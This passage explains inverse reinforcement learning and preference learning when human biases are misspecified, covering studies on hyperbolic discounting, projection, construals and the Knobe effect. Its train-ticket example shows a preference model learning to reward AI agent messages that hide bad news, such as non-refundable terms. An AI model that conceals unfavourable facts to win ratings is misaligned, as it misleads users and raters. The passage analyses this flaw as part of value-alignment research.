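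People face the same difficulty when they interpret one another, yet they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from observation alone. The Boltzmann model assumes that β is positive, which rules out anti-rational and indifferent people. This normative assumption avoids the theorem but leads to the wrong answer about the man's lunch.

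A different normative assumption can also mislead if it describes the wrong bias. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that attributes everything to hyperbolic discounting may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a machine acting on this inference might delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

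### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues asked whether a learner could discover a person's bias without a designer naming it in advance. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. The theorem still applies under this assumption, because someone who consistently seeks the worst outcome also plans the same way each time. They therefore added the assumption either that the person plans almost optimally or that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

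The researchers tested both versions in 2019 with simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. Some demonstrators planned optimally. Others were naive or sophisticated about temptation, looked only a short way ahead, or were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a version that chose with Boltzmann noise. The learner modeled the demonstrator's planner with a neural network and worked from 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then planned optimally using the rewards the learner had inferred, and measured how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plans earned.

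| What the learner assumed | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| The bias is unknown, but the demonstrator is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| The bias is unknown, but the rewards in 7,000 of the tasks are known | 89.5% |
| The bias is unknown, with neither further assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming a wrong one, but only with a further assumption. Without that assumption, the learner predicted behaviour unusually well but inferred nearly useless rewards. When the researchers moved the walls in the grids and kept the rewards the same, it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the learner that started by assuming near-optimal behaviour. A test of predictive accuracy would therefore miss this instance of the problem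 Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Using a neural network considerably reduced the reward obtained. With an optimal demonstrator, a learner that used an exact planning method obtained 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from tasks with known rewards. The exact method assumed that the demonstrator was optimal, but it still obtained 96% to 99% with most of the biased demonstrators when their choices contained no random noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works when the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, since the learner can then identify that square and go there. Adding Boltzmann noise to an optimal demonstrator reduced the exact method's figure to 8.7%, because it made no allowance for random mistakes. Systematic mistakes are therefore not always more harmful than random ones, and they do the most damage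 when they change where people end up, as they do at the snack shop.

Better planning networks would reduce the drawbacks of learning the bias, but inferring what a person wants would still require an assumption about how her behaviour relates to it.

### When a bias reveals more than rationality

A person's mistakes can be useful evidence if the learner knows how their bias works. A rational woman who walks past the snack shop to the café reveals only that she prefers the lunch. Suppose the man never makes random mistakes and the learner knows his discount rate. If he orders the lunch from home, the lunch must be worth more than 1.25 times as much to him as a snack. If he then gives in outside the shop, it must be worth less than twice as much. His inconsistency therefore reveals roughly how much he prefers the lunch.

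Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that many biases can make a person's rewards easier to infer. They simulated people by changing one part of the standard calculation of the best action at a time, to represent noise, optimism, an illusion of control, loss aversion, short-sightedness and other departures from rationality. Each simulated person acted in small random environments with 10 states and two actions, and had one of 64 possible reward functions. The learner knew the person's exact bias and used Bayes' rule to infer the rewards. For every type of bias except loss aversion, at least one strength of the bias led to better inferences than perfect rationality did.

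They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward function. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared a lot. The learner typically gave the correct reward function a probability of 0.50 when it observed these short-sighted drivers. When it observed the drivers who planned further ahead, the probability was 0.25, which is no better than guessing.

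A bias that the learner does not model has the opposite effect. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than making no inference. In the snack shop example, a learner that ignored the man's bias would be confident in the wrong answer, while someone who had never seen him would at least be undecided between snacks and lunch.

They also found that a learner that knew the type of bias often did much better than the Boltzmann model, even if it was wrong about the bias's strength. For example, the learner might observe the man both at home and outside the shop, and know that he discounts hyperbolically but not how strongly.

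| Discount rate the learner assumes | Lunch | Snack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 10 |
| 1 (correct) | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 4.4 |

The numbers change, but in each case the learner concludes that he prefers the lunch. This is encouraging for designers who know which bias is involved. Chan and colleagues used only simulated people, whose single bias was known exactly, and they point out that real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered.

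### How accurate the model of people must be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small mistake in a model of human behaviour can cause a large mistake about what people want. This matters because no such model will be perfect. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, a person may behave almost exactly as the learner expects, yet the learner may infer badly wrong rewards, with a squared error more than half the largest squared difference between any two candidate reward functions.

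The proof relies on an unlikely kind of person. She departs from the model only in an extremely narrow range around the actions that the learner happens to observe. These actions are much more probable for her than for the person in the model, but the range is so narrow that her behaviour as a whole hardly changes. Hong and his co-authors therefore looked for conditions that would exclude such cases, and found that a property called strong log-concavity is enough. It roughly means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive does not become more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not make her choose vanilla. Under this condition,

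expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 / c) × average difference between the real and assumed behaviour

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average covers the situations the person actually encounters, and c measures how sharply her action probabilities respond to changes in her rewards. Improving the model lowers this limit on the error. The bound does not keep the learner's error small in the snack shop example, because its model is far from accurate. Given the man's true tastes, the Boltzmann model predicts that he will walk on to the café 98% of the time, but he does so only 27% of the time.

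The researchers tested this in three grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They simulated people with short-sightedness, false beliefs about how their actions would work, and incomplete training. They also trained a network to imitate 10 real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. In each case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the learner's model came closer to the demonstrator's behaviour. Each task required inferring only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, which is much simpler than learning what a person values. Hong and colleagues also describe a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails, and warn that relying on the bound there could lead to a catastrophic mistake.

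Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, approach the problem from the other direction. They ask exactly which departures from the assumed model leave the learner with an acceptable reward function. One of their standards is that the inferred and true rewards must rank all policies in the same order. This happens only if the two reward functions differ by some combination of three changes:

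- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- adding a bonus for entering a state and taking it back, adjusted for discounting, when the person leaves
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average

A wrong model of how a person chooses does no harm if she behaves exactly as the model would predict after one of these harmless changes to her rewards. A wrong value of β meets this condition, because doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. The man at the snack shop does not meet it, because he prefers lunch but behaves outside the shop like a Boltzmann chooser who prefers snacks, and no harmless change to his rewards can reverse that preference.

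This standard treats a trivial error in the ranking the same as a complete reversal. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace it with a distance between reward functions, which is 0 when they rank all policies in the same order and can be as high as 1. A model is robust to a given departure if the distance between the inferred and true rewards stays within a chosen limit. They conclude that IRL is highly sensitive to misspecification and that very mild cases can lead to very large errors.

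They criticise the squared error that Hong and colleagues used because it does not reliably show whether two people want the same things. Multiplying all of someone's rewards by 10 produces a large squared error without changing her preferences. If she barely cares whether she has lunch or a snack, reversing that preference produces almost no error. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume the data identify a single best reward function, which is rarely true, and do not show how often log-concavity holds.

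The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every reward function a person might have, so one bad case breaks it. Hong and colleagues bound the average error under an extra condition, and their experiments cover a few biases that seem natural. Better models of people may usually lead to better inferences, but still offer no guarantee for the particular person the system is meant to help.

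Even a correct model of the bias may not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that when people discount hyperbolically, IRL generally cannot recover enough about their rewards to identify the best policy. In the snack shop example, if the snack were worth 10 and the lunch 11, a man with k = 1 and no random noise would choose the snack both from home and outside the shop. He would do the same if the lunch were worth only 9. Even a learner that knew his exact discount rate could not tell which meal he preferred unless it observed him ordering more than nine minutes before the snack would arrive. Chan and colleagues' more favourable results do not contradict this, because they concern particular environments and strengths of bias.

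### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) applied joint estimation to language models acting as agents. Three models played games in which an agent's own payoff could conflict with its partner's payoff, equality or the environment. The researchers gave the agents instructions describing 24 sets of priorities, so they had a record of the priorities each agent was supposed to have, which studies of people usually lack.

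Their method estimates how much an agent cares about each outcome, along with five features of how it decides: how consistently it picks the option it values most, how much it discounts the future, how often it plans only one step ahead, whether it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses at random. An agent that contributes little to a shared fund might care little about its partner, or it might fail to consider what its partner will do in later rounds. The method allows for both explanations by assigning a probability to each combination of preferences and decision-making features.

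This joint model predicted choices in new scenarios better than a model that estimated preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning. It also outperformed a model that took the instructions as the agent's true preferences and estimated only its decision-making. Across the three games, the estimated preferences correlated with the instructed ones at 0.87 to 0.92.

Like Shah and colleagues' near-optimal version, the method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by assuming that agents are close to rational unless the data indicate otherwise. Abels and colleagues accept that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from mistakes. The method gave agents instructed to care only about the environment an average environmental weight of 0.985 out of 1 in one game and 0.423 in another. The agents may have followed the instruction less closely in the second game, or the method may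 have counted a difference in how they made decisions as a difference in what they wanted.

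## Assuming that others know and want what the observer does

The learner in the snack shop example had a wrong model of how the man chose. An observer can also be wrong about what a person knew when she chose, or about what people in general like. Observers who lack this information often assume that others share their own knowledge and tastes, which psychologists call projection. In the curse of knowledge, people's own knowledge distorts their estimates of what others know. In the false consensus effect, people who make a choice tend to think it is more common than people who chose differently think it is.

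### Knowledge that people cannot set aside

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested whether people can predict the judgements of others who know less. They gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's earnings per share for 1980. Other students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and guessed the first group's average prediction. They should have ignored the actual earnings, because the first group had not seen them. The researchers measured the bias as

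w = (guess − first group's prediction) / (actual earnings − first group's prediction)

If the first group predicted $2.00 and the company earned $3.00, a guess of $2.40 gives w = 0.4. A w of 0 means the guesser ignored the extra knowledge, and a w of 1 means the guesser treated the first group as if it had known the outcome.

On average, guesses fell between these extremes. Paying 32 students for accurate guesses did not remove the bias, and the 13 of them who learned the right answer after each guess did no better than the rest. The bias was about half as large among 18 students who traded an asset whose payout equaled the first group's prediction, but the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The less biased traders were slightly more active, which may have helped the others.

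Another 31 students guessed the first group's predictions without seeing the actual earnings, and their guesses showed no bias. Extra information therefore made people worse at the task, which is an error by the standard of the ideal observer. The report on one company, Diamond Shamrock, suggests how this could happen. According to the report, an acquisition had reduced earnings by about 30 cents a share in 1979 and would probably cost less in 1980. Earnings did rise by about 30 cents, so the remark looks like an obvious clue to anyone who knows the outcome, but other readers may overlook it.

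*The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) examines how people predict what someone with a false belief will do. In the study's story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four containers. Participants estimated the chance that Vicki would look in each container first. Those who knew that the violin was in the red container, which now stood where the blue one had been, gave red a 34% chance, compared with 23% among those who did not know where the violin was. Knowing that it was in the purple container, which stood somewhere else, did not noticeably affect the estimates. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's own knowledge distorts such predictions when there is a plausible reason for the other person to act in line with it.

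The effect is smaller than this study suggested. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (*Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, 2014) repeated the task in seven experiments with about 3,000 participants and found an overall effect of d = 0.20, compared with 0.47 in the original. In the largest experiment, participants who knew that the violin was in the red container gave that container a probability of 22%, compared with 17% among those who did not know where the violin was.

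Even this difference may not be entirely due to knowledge. In one experiment, some participants read that the sister had rearranged the containers, but not that she had moved the violin. They gave the red container 29%, compared with 22% for those who read that the violin had gone to an unspecified container. Something other than knowing the violin was in the red container must have raised their estimates. The earnings experiment is better evidence that people cannot set their knowledge aside, although it used only eight companies and small groups.

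### Seeing one's own choices as common

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Sixty per cent agreed. On average, those who agreed estimated that 62% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33%.

Klein and colleagues confirmed the effect in much larger samples, using two scenarios from the same 1977 paper. In one, a supermarket wants to use a customer's recorded praise in a television advertisement. Among 7,205 participants, those who would give permission expected 69% of people to do so, while those who would refuse expected 43% to give permission (d = 1.18). In the other, a driver can pay a speeding fine or contest it because the ticket contains errors. Among 7,827 participants, those who would pay expected 72% of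 people to pay, while those who would contest the fine expected 49% to pay (d = 0.95). Both effects were larger than the originals (d = 0.99 and 0.80).

These estimates matter for goal inference because an unusual action reveals more about a person than a common one. Ross and colleagues also had the sandwich board students rate the personalities of two people who had supposedly taken part earlier, one who had agreed and one who had refused. The table shows how far the students' ratings departed from average, summed over eight traits (maximum 400).

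| | Ratings of the person who agreed | Ratings of the person who refused |
|---|---|---|
| Students who agreed | 120 | 125 |
| Students who refused | 140 | 107 |

The students who refused thought that agreeing revealed much more about a person than refusing did. Those who agreed saw little difference.

An ideal observer with the same estimates of how many people agree would also reach different conclusions about the two people. Suppose willingness to wear the board varies like visitors' generosity in the museum model. If 62% of people agree, those who agree average 0.31 standard deviations above the mean in willingness, and those who refuse average 0.52 below it. If 33% agree, the averages are 0.56 above and 0.28 below. A student who wrongly expects most people to refuse can therefore apply Bayes' rule correctly and still infer too much from someone's agreement.

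### When one's own choice is good evidence

In 1989, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that the students in these experiments were right to think their own choices were common. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) explains the argument with an urn containing an unknown mix of coloured chips. Someone who has drawn a blue chip should expect more blue chips in the urn than someone who has drawn nothing. A person's own choice is likewise a sample of one from the population, so people who choose differently have different evidence.

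The gap between their estimates should depend on what else they know. If that other knowledge is worth n observations, the estimates of someone who would agree and someone who would refuse should differ by 1/(n + 1) under a standard model of learning about a percentage.

| Value of other knowledge (n) | Correct difference between the estimates |
|---|---|
| 2 (every percentage seems equally likely) | 33 points |
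| 5 | 17 points |
| 10 | 9 points |
| 50 | 2 points |

The average difference across the four stories in the 1977 paper was 17 points. It was 29 points for the sandwich board, and 26 and 24 points in the two large replications. Differences of these sizes would all be reasonable for someone with very little other knowledge. Students presumably know a lot about other students, so the correct difference is probably smaller, but nobody measured how much they knew. As with the assigned essays, we can't tell from the size of the effect alone whether people made an error.

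Krueger and Clement therefore looked for tests that did not depend on this unknown quantity. In one, 122 students said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and estimated what percentage of adults would agree with each. The researchers compared these estimates with the published percentages. If the students had given their own answers the right weight, their errors should have been unrelated to those answers. Instead, they tended to overestimate agreement with statements they agreed with, and the average correlation between their answers and their errors was 0.16. Warning students about the bias did not reduce it, and neither did showing them the correct percentage after each estimate.

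The students' estimates were only slightly accurate, correlating 0.07 on average with the true percentages. Removing the influence of the students' own answers reduced the correlation to 0.01. Projection therefore accounted for almost all of their accuracy, as Dawes's argument would predict, even though they relied on it too much. Some of the excess might also be due to the comparison with adults in general, since a student's answers may better predict those of other students.

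Another experiment avoids that problem. 97 students considered the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and learned how one randomly chosen participant had answered. Statistically, that person's answer is just as informative as the student's own. But students who agreed with the statement gave final estimates 21 points higher than those who disagreed, while the other person's answer made a difference of only 10 points. When the two answers conflicted, they should have cancelled out, but students still leaned towards their own by 12 points. They also expected the other person to project about as much as they did themselves.

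A student could reasonably trust her own answer more if she suspected that the other person had answered carelessly. Suspected carelessness is a less convincing explanation for a further experiment, in which Krueger and Clement gave participants the unanimous answers of 20 randomly chosen people and still found the bias. With 20 unanimous answers and no other knowledge, a participant's own answer should move the estimate by only about 4 points. Dawes was right that some projection is justified, but people project more than the evidence supports.

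### A learner that assumes the person knew

A woman walks past a café near her office and has lunch at one further away. Suppose that, before observing this, a learner assigns equal probability to her preferring each café. If she knows both are open, she goes to the far one 90% of the time when she prefers it and 10% of the time when she prefers the near one. If the learner assumes she knew both were open, it infers a probability of 0.90 that she prefers the far café.

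Now suppose there was an even chance that she thought the near café was closed. If she thought so, she would go to the far one 90% of the time, whichever she preferred, and skip lunch otherwise. If she prefers the near café, the probability that she walks to the far one is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. Given that she walked there, the probability that she prefers the far one is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64.

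Standard IRL makes the first calculation. Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that it usually calculates the likelihood of behaviour from the true layout of the environment, as if the person had planned with the same map as the learner. On Camerer's scale, this is a bias of w = 1, whereas people fell between 0 and 1.

To avoid this error, a learner can infer beliefs and goals together:

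P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal) × P(belief)

This version of the formula assumes that what she wants does not affect what she believes. In the café example, it gives four possible explanations.

| Café she prefers | What she thinks of the near café | Probability before her walk | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Open | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Far | Closed | 0.25 | 0.32 |
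| Near | Open | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Near | Closed | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The two rows in which she prefers the far café again add up to 0.64. Her walk also raises the probability that she thought the near café was closed, from 0.5 to 0.64.

If she makes the same walk every day and her belief never changes, more observations hardly help. The probability that she prefers the far café rises to about 0.67 and stops there, because "prefers the near café but thinks it is closed" predicts her behaviour just as well. A learner that assumes she knows both cafés are open puts that probability above 0.99 after three days.

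A change in what she knows is much more informative. Suppose a friend tells her on the first day that the near café is open, and she turns back, as she would 90% of the time if she preferred it and 10% of the time otherwise. The joint learner assigns a probability of 0.83 to her preferring the near café. The learner that assumed she already knew assigns only 0.5, because it treats the walk and the return as equally strong evidence for opposite preferences.

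Joint inference needs some limit on the beliefs it considers, because almost any action can serve almost any goal if the person is assumed to hold a suitable false belief. Armstrong and Mindermann described a version of this problem for biases. One solution is to tie beliefs to what the person could have seen. For example, the optimal model in the restaurant stories of Gelpí and colleagues assumed that the walker did not know whether a restaurant was open until it came into view.

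### When people simplify the task

A person may also fail to use something in plain view. Rane and colleagues study construals, the simplified pictures of a task that people form to save mental effort. In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in an enclosed courtyard that she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building, but she treats every building as an obstacle and goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she considered the shortcut will conclude that she likes fast food.

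The researchers built this situation into three mazes. Each had a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks, some of which contained a light blue notch that people could walk through. A simulated person who preferred the pink goal but ignored the notches saw a route to it in only one maze, so she went to the yellow goal in the other two. A learner that inferred only her rewards was confident that she preferred yellow, while one that jointly inferred her rewards and her construal correctly concluded that she preferred pink.

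When 100 people watched the same routes, 70% also concluded that she preferred pink. In the three easier cases, where the person understood the notches or preferred the yellow goal, 98% or 99% got the preference right. People's judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of the joint learner and 0.76 with those of the learner that inferred only rewards.

These correlations are based on only four cases. The researchers also asked participants whether the person had realised that she could walk through notches, which may have led some of them to consider an explanation they would otherwise have missed. The experiment therefore shows that most people can allow for a construal when it is pointed out to them, but not how often they do so unprompted. Even with the prompt, 30% made the same mistake as the simpler learner.

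Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much reward a learner can lose by ignoring the construal. The limit is proportional to the largest difference between the true map and the person's, and to γ / (1 − γ)², where γ is the weight each step gives to later rewards. That factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. A small misunderstanding of someone's map could therefore cause a large loss of reward in tasks where distant rewards matter, although the limit does not show how large the loss usually is.

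Differences in how people picture a situation may also explain part of the false consensus effect. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports larger effects on questions whose options are more open to interpretation. One student may picture the sandwich board as a joke to share with friends, and another as half an hour of embarrassment. If each assumes that everyone else pictures it the same way, they will give different estimates of how many people would agree to wear it.

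### Raters who see only part of what happened

A preference model can make the café learner's mistake about raters. Suppose an AI agent books train tickets and sends a message about each booking. A rater compares two bookings but sees only the messages. Both tickets are non-refundable, but only one message mentions this. The rater values a refundable ticket 3 units more than a non-refundable one, and she assumes an 80% chance that a ticket is refundable unless the message mentions the terms.

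She therefore values the booking with the silent message at 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units more than the other, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that she will choose it 92% of the time. If developers train a preference model on the full booking records, as if she had seen them, it will score the booking with the silent message 2.4 units higher. The tickets are equally good, so the model has learned to reward messages that leave out bad news, even though she does not want them to.

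The same assumption can make the model reward unnecessary displays. If both tickets are refundable but only one message proves it, the proof raises her probability that the ticket is refundable from 0.8 to 1. That increase is worth 0.6 units to her, so she chooses the booking with proof 65% of the time. The model then learns to value the proof as if it improved the ticket.

A more accurate formula compares the rewards that she expects from what she saw. If o₁ and o₂ are the messages about bookings y₁ and y₂,

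P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E[r(y₁) | o₁] − E[r(y₂) | o₂])))

where E is her expectation. This explains her choices without giving the two non-refundable tickets different rewards. But it requires knowing what she assumes when a message is silent. Her choice between the two non-refundable tickets reveals only the product of that probability and the value of a refund, which is 2.4. A learner that wrongly assumes a probability of 0.5 will infer that a refund is worth 4.8 units instead of 3. To separate the two, developers could ask her what she assumed, or have her compare some bookings with the full records in front of her.

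A preference model can project raters' tastes, as well as their knowledge, onto users. If 70% of raters prefer short answers but only 40% of users do, a model trained on the raters' choices will predict 70% for users too. Dawes's argument applies here because those choices are legitimate evidence about users, but it is an error to treat them as the only evidence needed.

### Language models

Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave the violin task to three OpenAI models in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). GPT-5 showed no curse of knowledge. It gave a probability of about 100% that the character would look in the blue container, whether or not it was told where the violin was. The older GPT-4o-mini gave only 12% to 35%, apparently because it estimated where the violin could be instead of where the character thought it was. GPT-4o did better when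 it was told the violin's location, which is the opposite of the human bias. Some of its answers confused the blue container with the container's former position.

In Birch and Bloom's study, people gave a 59% chance that the character would look in the blue container when they knew that the violin was in the red one, and a 71% chance when they did not know where it was. Most of the difference between GPT-5 and people therefore comes from how certain they were, and only a small part from the curse of knowledge. People's caution is partly reasonable, since the character might walk to the spot where she left her violin without noticing that the containers had moved.

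Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how people would answer. GPT-5 predicted that they would give the blue container 80% to 85%, which allowed for some error, but less than people actually made. Between 15% and 21% of its written reasoning mentioned that people's own knowledge might affect their predictions. About half mentioned research findings, which suggests the model recognised the type of test, so its success may not carry over to less familiar situations.

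Later models do show the bias when they must act on what someone else knows. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as characters in scenes containing information that the characters could not have. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse, within earshot of a character who does not know Spanish. When asked what the mechanics said, the model playing that character mentions the mirror and the warehouse. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact, which let Zhang subtract lucky guesses.

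Across 11 models with public parameters, the models had characters use information from speech they could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and from speech they could not hear 72 points more often. When asked directly, most of the models correctly said whether the character could hear and understand the speech, so they had the relevant information but did not use it.

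Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed within 1 point of the guessing rate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used speech the character could not understand 26 points more often than guessing would explain, but more reasoning effort reduced this to 3 points. Good results could also depend on prompt details. The open-weight model Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points on unheard speech when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information. Four changes together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points.

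Playing a character is a different task from inferring what someone wants, but it affects inference when a value learner uses a language model to simulate people, as Gelpí and colleagues did to estimate likelihoods. If the simulated person acts on facts that the real one did not have, those likelihoods will be wrong. Zhang found that characters played by language models use facts they could not know in their actions as well as their speech. When characters played by four open-weight models chose between two places to search, changing such a fact shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

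Suppose a value learner simulates the woman who passes the near café, and the prompt states that she thinks it is closed. Her walking past is then no evidence of which café she prefers, so the learner should keep the probability that she prefers the far one at 0.5. If, in six runs out of ten, the simulated woman acts as if she knew the near café was open, the learner will put that probability at 0.68.

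Zhang stopped the models from making this mistake by giving them only what the character could observe, a remedy that isn't available for people. A game keeps a record of what each character has seen and heard, so its designers can easily remove everything else from the model's input. A value learner watching real people usually has no such record, so it has to infer what they noticed as well as what they wanted.

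## Reading side effects and outcomes as intended

Most actions have consequences that the person was not aiming at. Someone who drives to work knowingly adds to the traffic, but nobody infers that she wants traffic jams. In other cases, though, observers tend to call a side effect intentional if it does harm, and they judge a choice partly by how it happened to turn out. Both habits can lead them to attribute a goal to someone who never had it.

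### The chairman and the environment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, questioned 78 people in a Manhattan park about one of two versions of a story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In the second version, the programme helps the environment.

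In the harm version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. In the help version, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally, although he had the same aim and was just as indifferent to the side effect. This asymmetry is now called the Knobe effect.

A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who only cares about capturing a hill. His order moves soldiers either into the enemy's line of fire or out of it. When the order put the soldiers in danger, 77% said he had done this intentionally, but when it took them out of danger, only 30% did. Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame in the harm versions and 1.4 for praise in the help versions. Knobe suggested that this gap between blame and praise may explain why people judged intention differently.

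Klein and colleagues repeated the chairman experiment with 7,982 people, who rated how intentional the side effect was on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.34 when the side effect was harmful and 2.17 when it was helpful (d = 1.75, compared with 1.45 in the original). Of the findings in their project measured with Cohen's d, only the assigned-essay effect was larger.

Evelyn Rosset's *It's No Accident* (2008) describes a broader tendency to see actions as deliberate. Participants read sentences about actions that could be done on purpose or by accident, such as setting a house on fire, and chose the interpretation that fit better. Those who had to answer quickly chose "on purpose" more often. Rosset concluded that people first assume an action is intended and need further thought to see it as an accident, which resembles the incomplete correction that Gilbert and Malone describe.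 The chairman's case differs because the story makes clear what he knew and wanted.

### Bias or ordinary meaning

Participants in the harm version had read that the chairman only wanted profit, so they may have understood his goals and used the word "intentionally" to cover harm that someone knowingly accepts. Philosophers already disagreed about whether people ever bring about side effects intentionally. Michael Bratman held that they sometimes do. Alfred Mele held that they never do, but changed his mind after reading an early version of Knobe's paper. If the ordinary concept of intention has a moral component, the 82% used the word correctly.

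On a rival account, people call the harm intentional only because they worry that denying it would excuse the chairman. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, examine a 2021 experiment by Lindauer and Southwood that seemed to support this account. Participants tended to agree with a statement that the chairman did not intentionally harm the environment, but did so knowingly and should be blamed. This suggested that they would deny the harm was intentional once they had another way to blame him.

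Sytsma and colleagues object that anyone who wanted to blame the chairman also had to accept the denial, because a single statement contained both. So they asked 67 people to rank four statements covering every combination of intention and blame. For 52%, the top choice was that he acted intentionally and deserved blame, and for 21% it was that he deserved blame but did not act intentionally. In a second study, 250 people rated their agreement with the statements. They again tended to agree that he had acted intentionally, but the gap between the two blaming statements was small and only just statistically significant in a one-sided test. On balance, people who say the chairman acted intentionally seem to believe it.

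The participants' answers can still mislead someone trying to infer the chairman's goals from them. A person who hears that he harmed the environment intentionally may expect him to do it again even when there is no profit in it, though nothing in the story supports that prediction. A value learner that treats "intentional" as meaning "wanted" could therefore make an error that the participants did not make.

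### When an effect always accompanies the choice

IRL only assigns rewards to what happens, so it has no separate category for side effects. Suppose a chairman considers many programmes that each bring one unit of profit and one unit of environmental harm, and approves 88% of them. Under the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1, approving a programme must be worth 2 more to him than rejecting it. If p is his reward for a unit of profit and h is his reward for a unit of harm, we can infer only that p + h = 2 from his behaviour.

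The table gives four explanations that fit his behaviour equally well. The last column shows how often he would choose a harmful programme over a clean one with the same profit.

| Reward for profit | Reward for harm | What this implies | Chooses the harmful programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | He wants profit and is indifferent to harm | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | He wants both equally | 73% |
| 0 | 2 | He wants only the harm | 88% |
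| 5 | −3 | He dislikes harm but wants profit more | 5% |

Observing the chairman choose between harmful and clean programmes would show which explanation is right, but he may never face such a choice. Observing further approvals would not, however many there were.

The learner must then rely on its starting assumptions. A common one favours small rewards by penalising the sum of their squares. Among pairs that add up to 2, 1 and 1 has the smallest sum of squares, so the learner infers that the chairman wants harm as much as he wants profit. It would infer the same about a side effect that helped the environment. This learner doesn't reproduce the Knobe effect, because it treats every constant side effect as wanted, whether good or bad.

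The learner would do better if it knew what people usually want. Suppose it expects a reward of 1 for profit and −1 for harm, and is equally unsure about each. These add up to 0, so it has to raise both by 1 to explain the approvals. It ends with 2 for profit and 0 for harm, and concludes that the man does not care about the environment. If the side effect is helpful and people usually value it at 1, the expected rewards already add up to 2, so the learner does not change them. It concludes that he values the environment as much as anyone else.

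Going ahead therefore reveals something unusual about a person only when the side effect is harmful. This might partly explain why people react so differently to Knobe's two chairmen. But it cannot justify different conclusions about what the chairmen want, because both say they do not care about the side effect. A learner that treated their statements as true would assign a reward of 0 to both side effects.

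### Language models before and after fine-tuning

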